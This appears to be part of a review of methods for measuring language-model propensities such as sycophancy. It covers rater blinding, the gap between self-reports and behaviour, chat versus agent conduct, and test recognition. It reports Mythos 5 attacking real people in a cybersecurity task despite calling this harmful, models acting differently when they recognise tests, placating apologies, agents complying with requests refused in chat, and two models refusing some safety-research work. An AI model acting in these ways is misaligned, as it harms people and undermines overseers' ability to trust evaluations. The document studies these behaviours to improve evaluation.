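Reversed situations are rarely exact opposites. Resigning without another job is usually riskier than waiting, so a sensible model might give way more easily to the cautious user. The evaluator therefore needs many pairs, with the user defending the riskier option in some and the assistant defending it in others. Reversed statements have the same problem. Faulborn and colleagues used a statement in favor of a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections. The reversed version is that it is crucial to have a democratic leader who "works cohesively with parliament". Someone who thinks that leaders and parliaments should often clash could reject both.

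A model may also treat advice that someone wrote for it differently from advice it wrote itself. To check, the evaluator can take advice that the model sometimes gives unprompted and compare its replies when it wrote the advice with its replies when someone else did.

### Hiding which model wrote the reply

Raters may have heard that one model flatters its users and another is blunt. To keep this from affecting the ratings, evaluators usually remove the names, shuffle the replies and give each one a code, but that only works if raters can't recognize a model by its writing.

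Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a study that Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026. Seventy people and seven language models filled in personality questionnaires and described themselves in German. Each model did so ten times, which gave 140 self-descriptions in total. Ten people and six chatbots then rated each writer's personality from the text and guessed whether the writer was a person or a model. The human raters guessed correctly 83% of the time and the chatbots 67%.

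Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟* reports that the human raters recognised 95% of the human texts and 71% of the model-written ones. Eight of the ten raters mentioned length as a clue. On a subset of texts with more similar lengths, their accuracy fell to 74%, so matching length made the texts harder to tell apart but left other clues.

*Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* reports that clinicians who had not been told the source of replies in online therapy still identified it more often than chance, for both human and model replies. Telling one model from another may be harder than telling a model from a person, though a rater who has used Model A would probably recognise the way it apologises.

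Raters' beliefs about the source of an answer can affect their ratings even when those beliefs are wrong. In *A moral Turing test*, people's agreement with a moral judgement varied with whether they thought a language model had written it. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 shorten a model's answers and add typing errors to make them look human. A new group of 77 participants detected the model less often, and the bias in favour of AI shrank. Neutral rewriting can therefore make blinding more effective. Evaluators can check the blinding by asking raters to guess the source after scoring each reply. If most raters name Model A correctly, the blinding has failed, and the scores may partly reflect the model's reputation.

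The personality ratings in the Mainz study show how hard it is to infer a trait from prose. Human raters scored the models' texts higher than the human texts on all traits, particularly emotional stability. They may have detected a real difference in how the models present themselves, since the models also described themselves in the questionnaires as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than people did. But long, polished texts could also make a good general impression and so raise every score. The length-matched comparison covered guesses about authorship, not trait ratings, so it can't rule this out. To test it, raters would have to score the traits again from texts of equal length or from neutral rewrites.

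The models' questionnaire answers were stable, correlating at 0.88 between two tests a day apart. But the models differed less in the ratings of their free texts than in their questionnaire scores. One explanation is that the questionnaire differences are partly habits of answering questionnaires. Another is that short texts reveal little about anyone's self-reported traits. For texts written by people, the raters' judgements correlated with the writers' own questionnaire scores at only 0.28, and the chatbots' judgements at 0.33.

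Warning raters may not stop them from reading character into style. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) reports researchers' conclusion that people treat chatbots as if they had personalities even when they know a chatbot wrote the text. As with model judges, it is safer to ask raters about something specific, such as what the reply recommends.

### When hedging or apologising is the behaviour of interest

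These tests work best when style can be changed without changing content, which is often difficult with hedges. "Wait for a contract" and "I'd probably wait for a contract" recommend the same thing with different degrees of confidence. Deleting "probably" changes the judgement, but keeping it may preserve a writing habit that expresses no real doubt.

To tell whether a hedge is more than a writing habit, an evaluator can test whether its use varies with anything, such as the model's accuracy. Suppose a model answers 95% of one set of factual questions correctly and 60% of another. If it writes "probably" in 80% of its replies to both sets, the word gives a reader no information about how reliable an answer is. It gives some if the model writes it in 20% of replies to the easier set and 80% of replies to the harder one.

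An evaluator without an answer key can still test whether a model hedges out of habit by varying the strength of the evidence in the prompt. In one version of the resignation prompt, the user has a written offer and a start date. In another, the user has only had a friendly conversation with a manager at the new company. A model that hedges equally in both has a habit of hedging, but if it hedges more when the facts are unclear, it is expressing uncertainty that a neutral rewrite should keep.

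A political leaning of zero can come from a model that declines to take sides in every reply or from one that agrees with both sides. The formula can't distinguish these behaviours, so evaluations should report the share of neutral replies alongside the leaning. Even a neutral opening can be a writing habit. A reply may begin with a statement that there are good arguments on both sides and then present four for one side and none for the other, so labellers have to read the whole reply.

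Some evaluators want to measure social yielding itself, and for them Model A's apology is part of the evidence. A neutral rewrite removes that evidence, so a lower score afterwards doesn't show that the original score was wrong. The evaluator can instead compare conversations where the model has made a real mistake, conversations where it hasn't, and conversations where the user is pleased. If the model apologises at the same rate in all three, it has a verbal habit. If it apologises whenever a user is displeased, whether or not it made a mistake, it tends to placate people, even if its advice never changes.

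An evaluator can also measure how often users mistake an apology for a correction, the risk that Alnasser and colleagues warn about. The evaluator could show people Model A's replies with and without the apology and ask what the model recommends. If 5% of readers answer "resign now" without the apology and 30% do so with it, the apology has changed how a quarter of them understand the advice. It would then be a mistake to dismiss the apology as style, even though the model's advice is the same in both versions.

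In such cases it seems best to report separately how often a model apologises and how often it abandons its advice. Readers who care about tone or advice can then use these figures without agreeing on a definition of deference.

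## Whether answers to a probe predict what the model does

Stripping the style from a reply shows what the model recommends, but a model may recommend one thing in a test and do another when people use it. The difference matters most when the model can take actions, such as sending the user's resignation letter.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish between what a model can do (capability) and what it tends to do (propensity). A model may be able to keep its advice when a user objects and still tend to give in. One correct proof of a hard theorem is good evidence that a model can prove such theorems, but one conversation in which it keeps its advice is weak evidence of how often it does so. A propensity is a rate, and measuring it under one set of conditions shows the rate only for those conditions.

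Answering a questionnaire is itself behaviour, so a model that says in every run that it stands by its advice has a stable tendency to say so. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* suggests that training may shape how a model describes itself without making the rest of its behaviour match. If so, the model's answers could be stable but would predict little beyond its answers to similar questions.

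### Self-descriptions and behavioural tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, later published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gave 18 models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and on self-regulation. Twelve of the models, all trained to follow instructions, also did tasks adapted from psychology:

- a card game in which turning over more cards risks larger losses
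- a test of whether the model links social groups with good or bad words
- factual questions on which the model rates its confidence, as a test of honesty
- moral dilemmas that the model answers alone and then again after a user disagrees, as a test of sycophancy

Research on people predicts how traits should relate to these tasks. For example, people with more self-regulation take fewer risks. In the models, about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Only 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, and chance would give 50%. Qwen3 235B did best, with 82% of its links in the human direction. GPT-4o had 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but their confidence intervals included 50%.

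If no real links existed, only about 5% should have been significant, so the answers probably carried some information. Even a reversed link can help with prediction if it is stable. But an evaluator who took the answers at face value would have been wrong about half the time.

The team analysed each model separately, comparing runs with different temperatures, random seeds and standard system prompts. Such changes may hardly affect a model's dispositions, so a questionnaire might still distinguish a cautious model from a reckless one despite weak links between runs.

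Han and colleagues also instructed the models to play an agreeable character, then tested whether the models' scores revealed which runs had the instruction. When self-rated agreeableness was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a run had the instruction were about 52 times as high (a regression coefficient of 3.95). When sycophancy was one standard deviation higher, the odds were 1.03 times as high (a coefficient of 0.03), although the coefficient reached 0.32 with one way of writing the character. An agreeable character could also be firm, so steady sycophancy scores don't necessarily mean the models failed to play the part. But a character with strong self-regulation should take fewer risks, and instructing the models to play one had no reliable effect on their risk-taking in the card game.

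### Narrower questions, and questions asked elsewhere

Perhaps the Big Five are too broad. Even in people, such traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about the exact behaviour they were going to test, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. The models then did the task either in the same conversation or in a new one. The table shows the average correlation between what a model stated and what it did.

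| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the first three tasks averaged 0.40, similar to the figure for people's intentions, while the best Big Five trait for each task reached at most 0.07. For sycophancy, the link disappeared when the questionnaire was in another conversation. The models' answers were fairly similar in both set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire influenced the behaviour. A model that has just assessed a policy of resisting pressure tends to adopt it, so the questionnaire works partly as an instruction. Users don't start their conversations with a questionnaire, so the right-hand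 column is the better guide to ordinary use.

Averaged over the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between probe answers and behavior across separate conversations. Giving the models characters to play made their answers more consistent but did not restore the link in any of the other nine models.

The implicit-bias result is stable but reversed, in that models made more stereotyped associations in runs where they stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But the human studies they cite usually find a weak link in the opposite direction, so either result would have been consistent with theory.

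These correlations still come from runs of the same model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* compares models with each other, which is closer to what most evaluators want. In that study, 25 models answered a questionnaire about habits of language models, such as adding disclaimers, and 151 people rated a sample of the models' open replies. All five of the questionnaire's scales were internally consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, but the average correlation between a model's self-description and the human ratings was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18).

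The correlation for deference, which in that study means staying within the request and withholding judgement, was −0.10. With 25 models, the interval runs from −0.54 to 0.23, so a weak positive link remains possible. Noisy ratings do not explain the low average well. Ratings of guardedness were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to 0.78, but the actual correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, though its interval also included zero.

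In the same study, models' answers to direct statements did not predict their answers to short scenarios about the same tendencies. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. Checking the answers against a model judge could also have given false reassurance. On responsiveness, or how well a model adapts to and engages with a request, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's.

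### Asking a model to rate its own state

A model's reports about its internal states might be accurate even if its descriptions of its behaviour are a poor guide to what it does. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such reports with internal measurements in eight open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. They studied four states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, and take no position on whether models experience anything.

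To measure wellbeing, for instance, Martorell and Bianchi had a model write replies under instructions to be happy or sad. They recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and found the direction that separates the two sets. The internal score is the position of a later activation along this direction. Each model then held 100 conversations of ten turns. After every reply, they asked the model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9, and removed the question before continuing the conversation.

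The ratings mostly did not follow the internal scores. Over the ten turns, average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the corresponding scores fell. In the combinations of model and state that showed a significant positive link, the internal score explained 2.0% of the variance in the ratings when measured before the question and 13.6% when measured at the start of the answer. Both figures leave out the other combinations, so they overstate how well the ratings followed the scores overall.

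Asking about feelings changed the internal score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last reply changed it by just as much, so the mention of feelings was not the cause. This makes it hard to use such questions to learn the state of a model when nobody is questioning it.

When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's activations along one of the directions, its rating moved as expected in 25 of 32 cases. But a rating was more closely related to its own state's score than to the scores of the other three states in only 9 of 32 cases, close to the 8 expected by chance. By a finer measure, ratings were slightly more closely related to their own state's score than to the others.

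The 13.6% may exaggerate the link, because the second measurement comes from the same computation that produces the model's rating and may partly reflect the rating itself. The internal scores may also capture the mood a reply expresses, which need not reflect any underlying state. Still, a rating that doesn't follow the mood of the model's last reply is hard to defend as a measure of a deeper state. The association with the state before the question did not improve with model size, but the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so stronger models could differ.

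### The argument that answers don't carry over to agents

Many safety questionnaires describe a situation and ask the model to judge an action or choose one. One benchmark asks the model, as a babysitter, to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers to such questions do not necessarily predict how it will act as an agent. An agent is a language model connected to software, called a scaffold, that passes it information, carries out its commands and stores its notes.

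They describe four differences, the first of which is in the inputs. A questionnaire states the relevant facts in a few lines and usually makes the moral issue obvious, while an agent may have to notice both for itself. In their example, the questionnaire states that a new version will replace the model tomorrow, while the agent gets this fact in one email among others about lunch plans and a fire-safety policy.

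An agent's outputs differ from questionnaire answers because the agent builds its own actions out of many small steps, such as opening a file or sending a message, rather than picking from two or three listed actions. Each step may look harmless. An agent also sees the results of its steps and adapts to them, whereas most questionnaires end after one reply. Finally, the scaffold changes how the model processes its task by prompting it to plan, dividing up the task and giving it a memory.

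All four differences are real. Whether they change a model's propensities is a separate question, and the evidence on each is uneven.

| Difference | Evidence cited | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Trivial rewordings change models' answers | Whether an average over many wordings would predict conduct |
| Outputs | With tools, a model got 27.3% on questions about time, against 3.9% for a similar model without them | Whether tools change what a model tends to do |
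| Interaction | Models make more mistakes in long exchanges, especially after earlier mistakes | Whether their priorities change too |
| Processing | A planning method raised success in an arithmetic game from about 7% to 74% | Whether planning makes conduct better or worse |

The figures for outputs and processing, and most of the evidence on interaction, concern capabilities. By Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's own distinction, this is weak evidence about propensities. They also remark that if the effects of scaffolds were predictable from a model's bare replies, nobody would develop them. This too is weak evidence about propensities, because developers build scaffolds to make models more capable, and a scaffold could do that without changing how a model treats people.

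Studies that compare the same model's behavior in chat and as an agent provide better evidence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried out the same requests when acting as agents. In another study they cite, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. These results show a gap between chat and agentic behavior, but not which of the four differences causes it.

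They also concern levels, and an evaluator may only need a ranking. Suppose three models carry out 5%, 10% and 20% of harmful requests in chat, and 35%, 40% and 50% as agents. The chat results badly understate the danger but still rank the models correctly. If the agents' figures were 50%, 35% and 40%, the model that looked safest in chat would be the most harmful as an agent. Finding out whether chat results predict the ranking would take a study that tests many models both ways and correlates the results.

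Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. Still, anyone who uses a questionnaire to call agents safe has to supply evidence that the answers predict what agents do, because the studies of chat and agents make that doubtful. A claim about what a model advises in chat doesn't depend on that assumption, because the test closely resembles the use.

A model can say that an action would be harmful and still take it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's replays of a cybersecurity task. Claude Mythos 5 frequently carried out an attack in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard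 summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether proceeding would be harmful. The model had the same information in both cases, so a less detailed description of the situation can't explain the difference between its answers and its actions. The model did not mispredict its own behaviour, since the question was about harm and not about what it would do next. But an evaluator who inferred from its answers that it would hold back would often have been wrong.

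### Measuring a propensity from choices

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, estimate propensities from the tasks a model gets right and wrong, so the model never has to describe itself. They start from a standard formula for ability:

P(success) = σ(a × (θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, and a sets how steeply success rises with ability. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, both too much and too little can cause failure, so each item gets an "ideal band" with a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

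P(success) = A × σ(s × (θ − l)) × σ(s × (u − θ))

Now θ is the model's propensity. The first σ falls towards zero when the propensity is too low for the item, and the second when it is too high. If r is half the width of the band,

s = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1 / σ(s × r)²

These adjustments make the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band and keep it near one half at the limits, whether the band is wide or narrow. If there is no upper limit, the formula reduces to the formula for ability.

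One example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500. On the scale θ, where higher numbers mean more caution, the band for this item runs from −3 to 1. With a = 1, the chance of success is 100% for a model at −1, about 54% at 1, 17% at 2 and 4% at 3. The evaluator tests the model on many items with different bands and estimates θ as the value that makes its successes and failures most probable.

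The method requires a correct choice for every item. The gamble has one only because the goal is to maximise expected winnings. The formula can't be applied to a probe with no right answer until someone decides how much of the tendency is appropriate.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the method on 12 models and four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a tendency to answer questions beyond their knowledge. They instructed the models to show seven levels of each. The instructed and measured levels correlated at 0.90 or more in 37 of 48 cases. The estimates therefore respond to instructed changes in a propensity, as they should, at least on multiple-choice questions written to reveal these tendencies. Results were weaker for introversion, with a correlation of only 0.12 for one model.

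Researchers trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right. The program first used only ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities, then also used ratings of the propensities involved. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, adding ratings of the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge raised the average AUC from 0.676 to 0.694. The researchers then used six existing benchmarks that were not designed around a propensity. On benchmarks left out of training, propensity ratings raised the AUC by 0.019, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. On new questions from benchmarks included in training, the gain was 0.0015, which was not significant.

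A gain of 0.019 means that the program would correctly order about two more of every hundred pairs of a success and a failure. The improvement is small, but it appears where prediction is most useful. However, the added ratings describe the questions, not the models, so the test shows only that knowing which tendencies a question involves helps to predict failures. An evaluator of deference would also need evidence that a model with a higher measured propensity will behave differently in a new setting, which the test doesn't provide.

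### A battery of 28 propensities

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the approach to 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, conformity and need for power. Experts wrote a seven-level rubric for each propensity, from −3 to +3, and a language model wrote 8,376 items in total. Each item has a stated goal, one correct option, one option that a biased model would choose and one that is wrong for another reason.

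The battery therefore reintroduces both the rubric and the answer key. Its rubrics define how strong a tendency must be before it leads to the wrong choice, rather than grading replies as a marking guide does. Whoever writes the rubric and the goal decides which conduct counts as correct, so a model's score depends on that decision.

As a check, a second language model estimated each item's band from the item and its rubric, without seeing the intended band. It matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of the items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. An annotator could score 67% on the second measure without reading the items, because the battery uses six intended bands equally often and "−2 to +2" is within one level at both ends for four of them. Exact agreement ranged from 62% for cooperativeness to 6% for psychopathy.

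Romero and colleagues note that the battery has no ground truth, because the same rubrics guided both the writing and the checking. They have not yet used it to estimate any model's propensities, so there is no evidence on whether its scores predict anything. It may still be useful as raw material, because researchers can now use common definitions instead of each team writing its own.

### When a model recognises a test

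Every test of a propensity assumes that the model behaves in the test roughly as it does elsewhere. This may not hold if the model can tell that it is being tested. Questionnaires are especially easy to recognize as tests, because few users ask a chatbot to rate 44 statements about itself. Martorell and Bianchi cite work by Salecha and colleagues, in which models gave more socially desirable answers to questionnaires when they could infer that they were being assessed.

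According to Failure First's analysis of Anthropic's published report on Claude Mythos Preview, in 12% of evaluations the model mentioned, without prompting, that it might be in a test, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 never did. When asked to tell evaluations from real use, Mythos Preview was right 78% of the time. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the 12% is better read as a minimum. Recognising a test also does not show that the model changed its behaviour.

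If a model behaves differently in conversations it classifies as tests, the effect can be large. Suppose it gives in to users in 10% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 40% of those it classifies as real, and it classifies 78% of conversations correctly in both settings. In tests it will give in 0.78 × 10% + 0.22 × 40%, or about 17% of the time. In real use it will give in 0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 40%, or about 33% of the time, and running more test conversations would not close this gap.

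Models also mistake real situations for tests. In September 2026, after investigating several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that Claude had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was operating on the real internet. A model could be more careless if it believes nothing is real, so recognizing a test doesn't always make its results look too good. An evaluator can examine the effect of recognizing a test by giving a model the same task with more and less realistic details and comparing what it does. If its behavior changes, a single average won't describe how it behaves in either version.

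Because a model's answers can differ from its actions, the most direct test is to give it the work and record what it does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues used this method to test whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to help with some of the work.

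Tests of this kind cost more than questionnaires and are poor at ruling out rare behaviour. If a model did nothing wrong in 300 independent runs, its true rate of misconduct could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 cases in a million uses. Like any other test, they are also less reliable if the model can detect that the work isn't real.
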